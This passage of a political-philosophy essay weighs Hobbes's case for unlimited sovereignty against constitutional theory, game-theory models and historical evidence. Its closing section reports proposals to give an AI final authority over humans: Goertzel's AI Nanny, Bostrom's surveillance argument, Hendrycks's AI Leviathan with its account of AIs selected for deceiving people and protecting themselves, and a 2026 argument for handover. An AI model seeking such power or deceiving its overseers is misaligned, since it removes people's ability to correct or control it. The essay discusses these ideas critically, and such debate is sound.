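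Hart explains this by distinguishing a duty from a lack of power. Someone forbidden to cycle on the pavement has a duty not to, and breaks the law by cycling there. Rex has no duty to refrain from decreeing imprisonment without trial, but he lacks the power to make it law. If he issues such a decree, he breaks no law, but the decree is invalid, much like a will signed without the necessary witnesses. This kind of limit requires courts to treat the decree as void, but it doesn't require a superior to punish Rex.

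In a later chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart traces a chain of legal authority. A by-law of Oxfordshire County Council is valid because a minister's order authorised it, and the order is valid because a statute authorised the minister. The statute is valid because officials in Britain accept that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. The chain stops there because that rule is the test of legal validity, and asking whether it is itself valid is like asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is a metre long. Hobbes was therefore right that appeals to authority must end somewhere, but they end in a practice that many people share, which can include limits on every office.

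Someone could still say that the people who share the practice are the unlimited sovereign. The English jurist John Austin, who thought all law was a sovereign's command, said something like this about constitutional democracies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* reports Hart's objection that the people would then be commanding themselves. Austin and Hobbes had both said that a sovereign cannot command itself.

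Interpretation is a harder problem for Hart. Bishop Benjamin Hoadly told George I in a sermon of 1717 that whoever has final authority to interpret a law is its true lawgiver. If Rex decides what counts as a trial, the ban on imprisonment without trial may not restrain him much. The encyclopedia entry on constitutionalism replies that what a rule requires can differ from what its interpreter says it requires. Its example is New Zealand, where the courts may not strike down legislation for exceeding constitutional limits, and parliament has to observe those limits itself. How well this works depends partly on the rule. Mexico's one-term limit for presidents leaves little to interpret compared with a right to equality.

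Hart shows that law can limit every office, but he does not explain why anyone with an army would obey those limits. If Hart's imagined king, Rex, sends soldiers to arrest his critics, a judge may declare the order void while the soldiers carry it out anyway. Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are only words also applies to court judgments.

### The sovereign's need for consent

The American philosopher Jean Hampton based her reply on Hobbes's own theory in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). Hobbes's subjects keep the right to defend their lives, so each of them must go on judging whether it is safe to obey. Hampton concluded that Hobbes's sovereign rules only as long as enough subjects find it worthwhile to let him, which makes him more like an agent they can dismiss than a master.

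If she is right, the regress argument defeats Hobbes's own case for absolute sovereignty. The argument implies that whoever can end a ruler's power is the real sovereign, and in Hobbes's state the subjects can end it. Hobbes could avoid this conclusion only by denying subjects the right to save their own lives.

Hobbes could answer that one condemned man struggling with the executioner does not bring down a government. But as Spinoza saw, a king's power depends on the loyalty of his soldiers, who are subjects too. Hampton's reply is stronger than Kavka's or Hart's because it concerns power as well as law and uses premises that Hobbes accepts. If every ruler depends on other people's cooperation, they can enforce a limit on him without a higher authority if enough of them withdraw that cooperation at the same time.

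Arvan, in *Why Hobbes Cannot Limit the Leviathan*, says that Hobbes never gives a ruler a selfish reason to accept limits. Myerson (2008) offers one in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*. A leader is tempted to cheat past supporters of their rewards, but people who expect him to cheat won't fight for him, so he gains by giving his supporters some means of holding him to his promises. This may not protect anyone else, since a king can treat his generals fairly and still rob everybody they don't care about.

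### How two groups can restrain a king

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, used game theory to study how citizens who need each other's help can make a ruler respect their rights. In an example with invented numbers, a kingdom has two groups, weavers and miners, with 10 units of wealth each. The king can seize 4 units from either group. Resisting costs a group 1 unit. If both groups resist, the king falls and the victims get their property back, but if only one resists, the resistance fails.

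The king seizes 4 units from the weavers, with these possible results:

| | Miners stay passive | Miners resist |
|---|---|---|
| **Weavers submit** | Weavers 6, miners 10 | Weavers 6, miners 9 |
| **Weavers resist** | Weavers 5, miners 10 | Weavers 9, miners 9 |

The miners end up with 10 if they stay passive and 9 if they resist, whatever the weavers do. The weavers therefore expect no help, and they submit because resisting alone would leave them with 5 instead of 6. The king keeps what he took, and he could make himself even safer by giving the miners a share.

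The miners may think differently if the king is likely to rob them next. If he robs each group once over two years and neither helps the other, each loses 4. If they resist together the first time, he falls before he can rob the second group, and each loses only 1. A king who expects them to resist together has no reason to rob either group, so neither loses anything. Weingast calls a limit self-enforcing when it is in the ruler's interest to respect it.

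The groups still have to agree on what counts as robbery. The king will probably call his seizure a tax or a fine, and the weavers can't be sure what the miners will think. In this example, resisting is worthwhile for the weavers only if they believe the chance of help is above 25%. A rule that the king may not tax without a vote in parliament makes agreement easier, because both groups can see whether parliament voted. The rule can't stop the king by itself, but it helps each group know when to expect the other to act. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, call such rules focal points, and argue that a lasting constitution also has to lower the stakes of politics.

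The calculation resembles Hobbes's argument about distrust, and neither requires anyone to be especially good or bad. In Hobbes's state of nature, people attack because they expect others to attack. Here, they resist the king because they expect others to resist, and he restrains himself because he expects them to resist.

The model also shows that such an agreement may not protect a small, unpopular group. If the miners look only one year ahead, they lose 1 now by helping to bring the king down, and they avoid losing 4 if he would otherwise have robbed them next year. Helping is therefore worthwhile only if they think the chance that he would rob them is above one in four. A king who only ever robs a small, unpopular group may never face joint resistance, and his constitution may last a long time.

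Li, Roland and Xie (2022), in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, reach a result that counts even more against Hobbes. In their model, members of a king's council can fight for the throne in every period, and the winner can persecute others if the council votes for it. Peace is certain only if persecution needs a unanimous vote. Under any looser rule, endless war is possible, with every member fighting for the throne every time. This is probably because when a king can destroy his rivals, they can be safe only by becoming king themselves.

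### When the agreement breaks down

Hobbes's best reply is that an agreement on what a king may not do fails when people most need it. They can easily agree while he has no reason to break the rule. In a crisis, he will have a plausible excuse, some people will benefit from what he does, and each side will read the rule in its own favour. England's Petition of Right set a clear written limit on taxation in 1628, but civil war broke out fourteen years later.

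The record of written constitutions gives him some support. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 lasted no more than about sixteen years. But a constitution can end without a war, as several French ones did. The figure also means little unless we know how long absolute rulers last and how their rule ends (see "Which is more dangerous, weak government or unchecked government?"). And if every constitution faced the same constant risk of ending, only about one in 6,000 would survive two centuries. The American one has, which suggests that some arrangements are more durable than others.

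The early United States also supports Hobbes on one point. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast describe how the national government under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, found it virtually impossible to enforce its measures and had no reliable revenue of its own. Hobbes had warned that a state in this condition would perish. But a government can be too weak without being too divided, since the constitution of 1787 solved much of the problem by giving the national government the power to tax, while dividing that government among a president, two houses of Congress and the courts.

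The new constitution failed in 1861. In the *American Civil War Project*, Weingast argues that the constitution's written protections for slavery would not have been enough to stop an antislavery majority. Slaveholders relied on an informal balance between free and slave states. From 1796 the two sides had equal numbers in the Senate, so each could block national laws, and until 1850 Congress admitted new states in pairs. Most Northerners left slavery alone because attacking it would have harmed them and could not have succeeded.

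Immigration then made the North's population much larger, and attempts in the 1850s to bring in Kansas as a slave state failed. Abraham Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed, but he could not bind the next president to do the same. After Lincoln won the 1860 election, eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded.

Hobbes could fairly say that this was exactly his point. The agreement held while neither side could gain by breaking it, and when the balance shifted, nobody could settle the dispute except by force. The Supreme Court was formally the final judge, and in 1857 it ruled that Congress could not keep slavery out of the territories. But the Republicans refused to treat the matter as closed, and the court had no army to enforce its ruling. It is doubtful, however, that an absolute sovereign would have kept the peace. He too would have had to decide whether slavery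 could spread, and the losing side would have had the same reason to fight.

The peace before 1861 was also a peace between two groups of free people that left nearly four million others enslaved. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that apart from slavery, American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800. It became self-enforcing again after the war, though only for white men.

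### England after 1689

In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes predicted that once peace returned, the English would generally accept that a sovereign's powers are indivisible, at least until they forgot their miseries. The monarchy returned in 1660, and within thirty years the English had divided its powers more firmly than before.

Weingast applies his model to England in the 1680s, and it fits closely. In the early 1680s Charles II moved against the Whigs, the party most hostile to royal power, with Tory support. His brother James II then turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 leading men of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. James fled to France. The Bill of Rights of 1689 declared that a king could not suspend laws, raise taxes or keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. No court stood above King and Parliament to enforce these limits,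 but the king and both parties now knew what the parties would resist.

King and Parliament have not gone to war since. Supporters of James's family fought to restore it to the throne, most seriously in 1715 and 1745, but those wars were over who should be king.

A defender of Hobbes can reply that England had simply found a new sovereign. By the usual constitutional theory, no law limits what the monarch, Lords and Commons can enact together, so their joint power is as absolute as any in *Leviathan*. That is true, but a new law needed the consent of all three, and in the decades after 1689 the Commons controlled taxation while the monarch commanded the army and chose the ministers. This was the mixed monarchy that Hobbes had compared to three men growing out of one body, and it lasted well over a century, until the Commons had gradually taken over most of the crown's share of power.

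## Which is more dangerous, weak government or unchecked government?

England divided power after 1689 and kept the peace, but it is only one country. Hobbes had another argument, which does not depend on limits to a ruler's power being impossible. He thought subjects had little to fear from an unlimited ruler, because a ruler gains nothing by ruining them. This claim is partly about incentives, which simple algebra can test, and partly about how many people have suffered with and without such rulers.

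### What a selfish king would take

In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes expects any ruler to be selfish but prefers a monarch, because no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor or too weak to fight their enemies. A corrupt member of an assembly, however, may gain more from giving treacherous advice or from a civil war than from general prosperity.

The American economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, recalls reading about a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy the best government because the king owns the country, and an owner fixes the wiring in his own house. Olson found some support for the villager's view in the story of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily but also suppressed bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a bandit who robbed them and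 moved on.

Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People then produce little, so there is little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out gets more by taking only part of what people produce, because they then keep producing. He also gains by forbidding murder and building roads, because he can tax the extra production that results. Olson calls this stake in his subjects' prosperity an "encompassing interest".

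An invented example shows how far a king's self-interest protects his subjects. Suppose a country would produce 100 units of wealth a year without taxes, and produces 100(1 − *t*) at a tax rate of *t*. A king who lives on taxes alone collects 100*t*(1 − *t*), which is highest when *t* is 50%. Output is then 50, and the king and his subjects get 25 each. He has no reason to raise the rate further, since at 60% he would collect only 24.

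Hobbes is right here to the extent that neither the king nor his subjects want a tax rate above 50%. Below that, their interests conflict. At a rate of 30%, output would be 70, the king would collect 21 and his subjects would keep 49. If he raised the rate to 50%, he would collect 4 more, and they would keep 24 less.

Now suppose a ruling group also earns 40% of the income people have left after tax. Its total income is 100*t*(1 − *t*) + 40(1 − *t*)², which is highest when *t* is about 17%. Output is then about 83. The group takes less because high taxes reduce its own earnings as well as everyone else's. The larger its share of the country's earnings, the less it takes:

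| Rulers' share of after-tax income | Tax rate they choose | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 |
| 10% | 44% | 56 |
| 40% | 17% | 83 |
| 50% | 0% | 100 |

The last row is possible only because the example leaves out the cost of courts, roads and armies. McGuire and Olson (1996) include this spending in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. They prove that a ruling majority that earns income in the market always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would, and that a majority that earns a large enough share of the country's income redistributes nothing.

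Hobbes's argument supports preferring a king to roving bandits, but it supports rule by a large majority more strongly than rule by a king. His suspicion of assemblies still has some force, because an assembly made up of narrow lobbies could do more damage than a secure king. Olson estimates that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has reason to keep asking for favours until they cost the country a hundred times what the lobby gains.

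A ruler's interest in total output also does little to protect any particular subject, because robbing one family barely changes a country's output, whether the ruler is a monarch or an assembly. Hobbes admits in chapter 19 that a monarch may strip a subject of everything he owns to enrich a favourite or flatterer, and calls this a great and inevitable inconvenience. He replies that assemblies have more favourites, with more relatives to advance.

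The model's biggest weakness is the assumption that rulers mainly want revenue. Olson himself says autocrats do the most harm through their appetite for military power, prestige and territory. A ruler may also prefer a poor country he controls to a rich one he might lose. Merchants who prosper can pay for an army, and rebels can use the railways that carry grain. Such a ruler has a reason to keep his subjects poor, which Hobbes says no king has.

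### Kings who expect a short reign

Suppose a mill is worth 100 coins and yields 10 coins a year in tax. A king who expects to rule for another 30 years will collect 300 coins if he leaves it alone. If he expects to fall within a year, he gains more by seizing the mill and selling it for 100. Olson says a ruler with no reason to care about the future becomes a roving bandit again.

A miller who fears that the king will confiscate his mill will not build it. The king would like to promise not to seize it, but no judge can hold him to his word. Bodin had treated a sovereign's inability to bind himself as part of what makes him sovereign. For Olson, this inability also reduces the king's own revenue, since he cannot tax what his subjects are afraid to build.

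Kings had good reason to expect short reigns. *Killing Kings* (2011), the criminologist Manuel Eisner's study of 1,513 European monarchs who ruled between 600 and 1800, found that about 22% died violently. Murder caused about 15% of all deaths, or roughly 1,000 murders for every 100,000 years of rule. Modern dictators mostly have to fear their own colleagues. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, and insiders removed about two-thirds of them.

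Hobbes thought the monarch should choose his own successor, because otherwise his death would return everyone to war. Olson agrees that a known heir helps, and thinks this may be why people accepted hereditary kings, although a king's son is rarely the best person for the job. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell (2014) found that European monarchs were less likely to lose their thrones where the eldest son inherited. But the ruler has to rely on others to carry out his choice after he dies, and any institution strong enough to guarantee the succession would also be strong enough to restrain him while he lived.

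Olson claimed that economic growth under dictatorship lasts only one or two dictators' reigns. China's growth, which began in the late 1970s, has continued under a single party and several leaders. That is hard to reconcile with his claim, though the party limited its leaders' terms for much of that time. Broader evidence fits his view better. Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson (2019) studied 184 countries from 1960 to 2010 and estimated that becoming a democracy raised income per head by about 20% over 25 years. Countries often become democracies during an economic slump, so part of the later growth might be recovery, although the researchers tried to allow for this.

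### Han Fei's mediocre rulers

Han Fei, a Chinese thinker who wrote in the third century BCE as rival kingdoms fought for control of China, defended absolute monarchy but expected little of monarchs. He was at least as pessimistic as Hobbes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy* quotes his estimate that a state had hundreds of offices and no more than ten honest men to fill them. He warned kings that a minister refrained from murdering his ruler only until he had gathered enough accomplices. Pines (2013), in *Submerged by Absolute Power*, finds this warning odd, because subordinates murdered only six rulers in Han Fei's era, compared with more than fifty in the era before it.

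Han Fei's opponents objected that unlimited power would serve a tyrant as well as a sage. In a passage that Pines translates, Han Fei replies that great sages and monstrous tyrants each appear once in a thousand generations, so the system should suit the average rulers who come between them. He argues that waiting for a sage would give people one good generation in a thousand, while giving average rulers clear laws and unquestioned authority would limit calamity to one generation in a thousand.

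Hume's maxim was to design a constitution as if every man were a knave, whereas Han Fei would design it for a mediocre ruler and accept the occasional disaster. His approach is sensible if disasters are as rare as he claims and not too large, but he offers no evidence that only one ruler in a thousand is a tyrant. He also treats the number of tyrants as fixed, although having nobody who can contradict him may make a mediocre ruler worse.

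Mediocre rulers are also easy to deceive. Han Fei saw that when a king relies on his own eyes and ears, his underlings embellish what he sees and hears. He advised the king to rely instead on fixed laws, judge officials by whether their results match their proposals, and keep his own likes and dislikes out of his decisions. The historian A. C. Graham remarked that an elementary computer could do everything left for such a ruler to do. Pines suspects that Han Fei's real aim was to subject the king to impartial laws, and points out that Han Fei never explains who would give the king honest reports.

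China's famine of 1959–61 is an extreme example of this problem. Local officials who were afraid to disappoint their superiors exaggerated the harvests, and the government took grain from villages that had none to spare. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million. Olson's settled bandit would have wanted to prevent the famine because he depends on his subjects' taxes, but that interest does little to protect them if nobody dares tell him they are starving.

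### Violent death without a state

The best-known evidence for Hobbes is in Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which compares the share of deaths caused by warfare in societies with and without states. Pinker's average was about 15% for 21 archaeological sites and about 14% for eight hunter-gatherer societies that anthropologists had studied. He put the share for the whole world in the twentieth century at about 3%, even counting genocides and man-made famines.

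Critics object mainly to the choice of cases. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argued that Pinker's sites were ones where archaeologists had found unusually many violent deaths, so their average is a poor guide to prehistory in general. Individual sites are also hard to interpret. *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence* (2024) cites a growing literature that finds significant violence in small societies once thought peaceful. One of its examples is Nataruk in Kenya, where some researchers believe attackers killed a group of foragers about 10,000 years ago. Others think some of the supposed wounds are damage to the bones after death.

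Population size also complicates comparisons of death rates. A raid that kills 10 people in a band of 50 kills a fifth of the band, whereas no large country loses a fifth of its people in one raid. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (Basava, 2025) reviews a study in which Falk and Hildebolt found that war deaths scale with population size whatever the form of society. They concluded that people in small societies are not inherently more violent. That is a fair point about their character, but Hobbes could reply that a person in the band of 50 still faces the higher risk.

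Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, found 148 lethal events in the early ethnographic records of 21 mobile forager societies, drawn from a standard cross-cultural sample. More than half of the events had a lone killer. Almost two-thirds resulted from accidents, quarrels between families, executions within a group, or personal motives such as rivalry over a woman. The Tiwi of northern Australia accounted for nearly half of all the events. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of the deaths were homicides and that few occurred in wars.

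The economist Samuel Bowles, whose work Fry and Soderberg had criticised, replied in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (Bowles, 2013) that they had attributed claims to him that he had not made. He said he had been asking a different question, which was whether fighting between groups was deadly enough to affect human evolution.

It hardly matters to Hobbes whether a man dies in a war or in a quarrel over a woman. His state of nature consists of individuals with no judge between them, so a list of personal quarrels that ended in death fits it rather well. But Fry and Söderberg counted events and did not calculate how likely anyone was to be killed. The anthropologist Richard Lee calculated a rate for the !Kung of the Kalahari, who had a reputation for gentleness. He recorded 22 killings over fifty years, or about 29 a year for every 100,000 people. That is far above the rate in most rich countries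 today, but European kings were murdered at more than thirty times the !Kung rate.

Evidence about foragers may not apply to larger societies. Olson argues that a band of 50 or 100 people can keep order by agreement, because each family gets a large share of the benefit and can see whether the others are cooperating. In a population of a million, someone who helps keep the peace bears the whole burden of helping but gets only about a millionth of the benefit.

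Evidence from Europe is closer to Hobbes's own case. Eisner's earlier work on homicide suggests that western Europe had something like 20 to 40 homicides a year per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages, compared with about one in the twentieth century. The growth of states probably contributed a lot to the fall. But homicide fell in England and the Netherlands, where rulers faced strong limits, as well as in countries with absolute kings. This is good evidence that people need courts and constables, but it does not show that a ruler must be above the courts.

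### Killing by governments

In *Death by Government* (1994), the American political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting the roughly 38 million he estimated had died in battle. He attributed about 138 million of the murders to totalitarian governments, 29 million to authoritarian ones and 2 million to democracies. Most of the democracies' victims were foreigners killed in wars and colonies.

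Many of Rummel's numbers are too high. He collected published estimates, including poor ones, and settled on a figure between the extremes. Tomislav Dulić checked his figures for communist Yugoslavia and found that they relied on exaggerated sources. Rummel's Soviet total of about 62 million is far above what most historians have accepted since the archives opened. His categories also tilt the comparison somewhat towards his conclusion, because mass murder is one reason people call a government totalitarian. Still, the gap between 138 million and 2 million is so large that the totalitarian figure could be several times too high without changing the ranking.

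Christian Davenport's *State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace* (2007) is more systematic, using yearly data on 137 countries from 1976 to 1996. He found that democracies repressed their people less, though the benefit was smaller when a government faced violent conflict at home. Elections and competition for office made more difference than institutions that can block the executive. In earlier work with David Armstrong, Davenport found that small steps towards democracy made no visible difference until a country was already quite democratic. One problem with such studies is that their measures of democracy and repression partly overlap, since a government that bans opposition parties will score badly on both.

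A defender of Hobbes could say that many of the twentieth century's worst rulers, including Lenin, Mao and Pol Pot, came to power because an earlier government had collapsed. Barbara Harff (2003) examined 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, and found that 35 of them led to genocide or political mass murder. Such killing was much more likely under an autocratic government. If she is right, the danger is greatest when order breaks down and the people who restore it answer to nobody, yet this is when Hobbes expects subjects to accept an unlimited ruler.

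How societies treat enemies in war offers less support for either side. Basava coded 73 societies from around the world for how likely they were to kill different kinds of enemies, such as captives and children. Larger and more centralised societies were not clearly more or less likely to kill indiscriminately. An older study of 42 societies by Keith Otterbein found that centralised ones were more likely to kill women and children. Basava did not separate wars within a society from wars against outsiders, so the results do not show whether rulers are more careful with people they tax.

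### Civil war and half-finished democracy

Hobbes predicted that divided power would lead to civil war. Håvard Hegre and colleagues (2001) tested a similar claim on data from 1816 to 1992, using the Polity index, which scores countries from −10 (complete autocracy) to +10 (complete democracy). Strict autocracies and full democracies had few civil wars, while governments in between had the most, even after they had had time to stabilize. Recent change toward either democracy or autocracy also raised the risk.

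Hobbes could cite half of this result in his favor. A government whose ruler can neither control nor dismiss parliament closely resembles the mixed monarchy Hobbes warned about. But he would have expected the countries at the top of the scale to be the most violent, because they place the strongest limits on their rulers.

James Vreeland (2008) then showed that the result might come from the way the index was made. Two of its components have a category for factional politics, and the coders sometimes assigned it because groups were already fighting, so a civil war could itself put a country in the middle of the scale. When Vreeland removed those components, the connection between middling governments and civil war disappeared. Zachary Jones and Yonatan Lupu (2018) used a method that does not assume any particular shape for the relationship. They found some support for more minor armed conflicts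 in the middle of the scale, but none for more repression.

If the middle ground between autocracy and democracy really is dangerous, people living under an autocrat have reason to be cautious even if they think autocracy is bad, because they may have to go through years of danger to reach a stable democracy. Luther made a cruder version of this argument when he said that mobs do more harm than tyrants. He was thinking of armed peasants, and armed revolt does have a poor record. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2011) examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them attempts to overthrow a government or expel an occupier. About 26% of the violent campaigns succeeded, against 53% of the mainly nonviolent ones. People may choose nonviolence where their chances are already better, and its success rate has fallen since 2010. Still, people under a tyrant can resist without violence,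 so they need not choose between submission and armed revolt.

### Somalia without a government

Somalia's central government collapsed in January 1991, when rebels drove out the dictator Siad Barre. In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared 18 measures of welfare between Barre's last years and 2000–2005, when the country still had no effective central government. Fourteen had improved. Life expectancy had risen from about 46 years to about 48, and infant deaths had fallen from 152 to 115 per thousand births. But adult literacy had dropped from 24% to 19%, and school enrolment had also declined.

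Leeson's choice of dates helps his case a good deal. His comparison skips most of the 1990s, including the war and famine that killed more than 200,000 people after the government collapsed. His baseline is also an exceptionally bad government, which had bombed its own city of Hargeisa in 1988. Some of the improvement came from medicine, foreign aid and money sent home by Somalis abroad, and would probably have happened under most governments. The figures are also rough, because Somalia had no government to keep good statistics.

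Leeson claims only that having no government can be better than having a very bad one, not that it is better than having a good one. Even this contradicts Hobbes, who thought that nothing a sovereign does to the people in general compares with the miseries of life without one. Hobbes could reply that Somalia was never quite a state of nature, because clan elders settled disputes by customary law and Islamic courts punished thieves in parts of the capital. But if so, people without a sovereign had produced some of the order that he thought only a sovereign could provide.

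Barre's government also shows that a state can be weak and unchecked at the same time. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson similarly treat the power of the state and the power of society as separate scales, and argue that liberty survives only where both are high. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), Songhori had AI language models score twelve countries on both scales, decade by decade. Britain's state and society grew stronger together. After the revolutions in China and Iran, the new state soon outgrew the society that had made the revolution. Somalia ended at about 2.6 out of 10 for the state and 4.6 for society. These scores illustrate the theory more than they test it, because the models were probably trained on the same histories everyone else reads, and their scores for changes in state power hardly matched those of human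 experts.

### What power does to people, and who wants a strong ruler

Spinoza and Locke thought that power would make most people worse. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) tested this by putting volunteers in charge of small groups and letting them decide how much real money everyone received. Leaders could pay themselves more by choosing options that left the group as a whole with less. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders were more likely to do this when they had more followers and when they had more options. In the second, with 240 participants, people who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but power affected them too as the game went on.

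The argument about sovereignty is much the same whether power changed these people's characters or only gave them better opportunities, because either would be a reason to watch them. But a laboratory game is very different from a monarch's rule. The leaders ruled for minutes, over people they would never have to face again, with no dynasty to protect and no rebels to fear. The experiment is more relevant to Luther's hope that a tyrant's conscience may restrain him than to Hobbes, who expected rulers to be selfish.

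People who believe that the social world is dangerous tend to be more authoritarian. Perry, Sibley and Duckitt (2013) combined the results of earlier surveys and found a moderate correlation between this belief and right-wing authoritarianism, a scale that measures willingness to obey authorities and see them punish people who break the rules. Fear may be part of the cause. When Duckitt and Fisher (2003) had students in New Zealand read a description of a violent and disorderly future for their country, the students' answers became more authoritarian.

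More recent work suggests that the connection depends on what people mean by danger. Clifton and Kerry (2023) argued that the usual questionnaire mostly covers dangers that worry conservatives, such as crime and the breakdown of order. They found that a general belief that the world is dangerous explained very little of people's political attitudes. The belief that the world has a natural hierarchy, in which some things and people really are better than others, explained much more. They studied political attitudes in general rather than the wish for an absolute ruler, but their findings give some reason to doubt that fear alone makes people want one.

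These correlations don't show whether the people who want a strong ruler are right. They may live in dangerous places, and a strong ruler may or may not make those places safer. The usual questionnaire also has questions about criminals and chaos, which correspond to Locke's "polecats", but hardly any about what governments do to people, which corresponds to his "lions".

### A rare catastrophe against steady harm

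Suppose a government with checks loses 100 lives a year for every million people because it is slow to stop riots and handles emergencies badly. Absolute rule loses only 50 in an ordinary year, but occasionally a ruler kills 50,000 per million. If that happens once in 200 years, absolute rule loses an average of 300 lives per million each year, three times as many as the government with checks. If it happens once in 1,000 years, the two lose the same number, and if it is rarer still, absolute rule is safer.

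We can't tell from any historical record whether weak or unchecked government is more dangerous. To distinguish a disaster every 500 years from one every 2,000, we would need thousands of years of data on similar countries. Researchers can pool many countries to get enough data, but then they have to treat medieval France and modern Cambodia as similar. The death totals also depend on very few cases. By Rummel's count, the Soviet Union, communist China and Nazi Germany committed about 70% of all murders by governments, so a researcher who left out those three would get a very different estimate of the danger of unchecked power.

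Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen described a real case of this kind in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989). India has had elections and a fairly free press for most of its independent history, and has avoided a famine on the scale of China's, which killed nearly 30 million people by the estimate they used. But China had also done much more to provide basic health care and food in normal times. Drèze and Sen calculated that with China's death rates, India would have had about 3.9 million fewer deaths a year in the 1980s. At that rate, ordinary deprivation in India killed as many extra people every eight years as the famine had killed in China.

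Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths might conclude from this that China had the better system. Others would give extra weight to a catastrophe that destroys whole villages at once, or one that a government caused. They might also care who dies. A ruler who leaves 95% of the people in peace and kills the rest could have a lower death toll than a negligent parliament, but the 5% would have every reason to prefer the parliament. More data would not settle these disagreements, since both sides may already accept the same figures.

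The comparison between India and China also combines health policy with form of government, though the two can vary separately. The Indian state of Kerala and Sri Lanka both achieved low death rates under elected governments by spending on clinics and schools. India could have copied China's rural health care without copying its form of government. It is harder to see how China could have ensured that it avoided the famine without letting people contradict its rulers.

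## Proposals to give an AI the final say

Chinese officials were afraid to tell their rulers about the famine, and nobody could overrule the rulers whose policies had caused it. Since about 2012, several writers have suggested dealing with bad rulers and dangerous subjects by instead putting an artificial intelligence (AI) above both. An AI sovereign would have final authority over human affairs, and no human institution could overrule it. Handover means deliberately transferring control over humanity's future to an AI that people judge trustworthy.

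Some of these proposals would give an AI far less power than a sovereign has, and the arguments for the proposals differ. The earliest rely on an argument much like Hobbes's, that the world is too dangerous without a common power. The proposal that drew the most criticism in late 2026 does not depend on pessimism about human nature.

### Machines to keep the peace

In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published an article asking whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny". He worried that people would create terrible weapons, or a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), before anyone understood how to do so safely. The Nanny would be somewhat smarter than people, have access to surveillance systems worldwide, and control a large force of robots. It would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work, help end disease and scarcity, and hand control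 to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel follows Hobbes in thinking that people need a power strong enough to stop them all, but he is less willing to leave that power unlimited. He would build the Nanny with a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand, and with an instruction to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its goals. But these limits are like those on Bodin's king, who had to obey the laws of God and nature but answered to nobody in the realm if he broke them. If the Nanny misjudged what the majority would oppose, the majority could not correct it. Bodin said that a Roman dictator was not sovereign because he became a subject again when his term ended. The Nanny's term would also end, but only for a more powerful machine to succeed it.

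The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more careful version of the security argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been good or mixed so far, but humanity may one day draw a black ball, a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it unless that civilisation is much better policed than ours. His example is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from ordinary materials. He thinks such a discovery would be fatal today because states cannot reliably cooperate with each other or stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, and because a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

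If one person in ten million had that last motive, about 800 of the world's eight billion people would have it. Hobbes's common power keeps the peace largely by reassuring frightened neighbours, but it could not reassure or deter these 800, so the police would have to catch all of them before they acted. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. AI would screen the recordings, and human officers would review anything suspicious. He also describes states that strike first because they fear that a rival will, which Hobbes called "anticipation", though these states have more powerful weapons.

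Bostrom presents his hypothesis as a reason for worldwide surveillance and strong global government, which other reasons might outweigh. He does not draw Hobbes's conclusion. People still make the decisions in his example, and he warns that these powers could themselves produce a tyranny. The same arithmetic applies to the people who would run the system. A force of a million officers would have about a one-in-ten chance of including somebody who wanted to destroy civilisation, and it would surely include many who wanted to rule it.

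In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competing companies and armies will give the most power to whichever AIs get results, including those that deceive people or protect themselves. He expects selfish AIs to become common as this repeats. One of his remedies is a group of cooperating AIs strong enough to restrain the others, which he calls an "AI Leviathan", after Hobbes.

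Hendrycks's state of nature is inhabited by machines, so his argument supports a police force for AIs but gives no reason why people should obey it without question. His proposal also has the problem of Kant's master who needs a master. The AI Leviathan has to be less selfish than the AIs around it, but the same companies would presumably build it under the same competitive pressure.

### The case for handover

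The handover proposals of 2026 go beyond security and would let an AI decide what humanity should aim for. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), comes closest to arguing from human failings. According to the essay, people have each virtue only to a limited degree because evolution does not select traits for their morality, whereas designers could make an AI as compassionate or honourable as they liked. An AI could also be far more intelligent than people, and fast enough to handle a crisis that left them no time to think.

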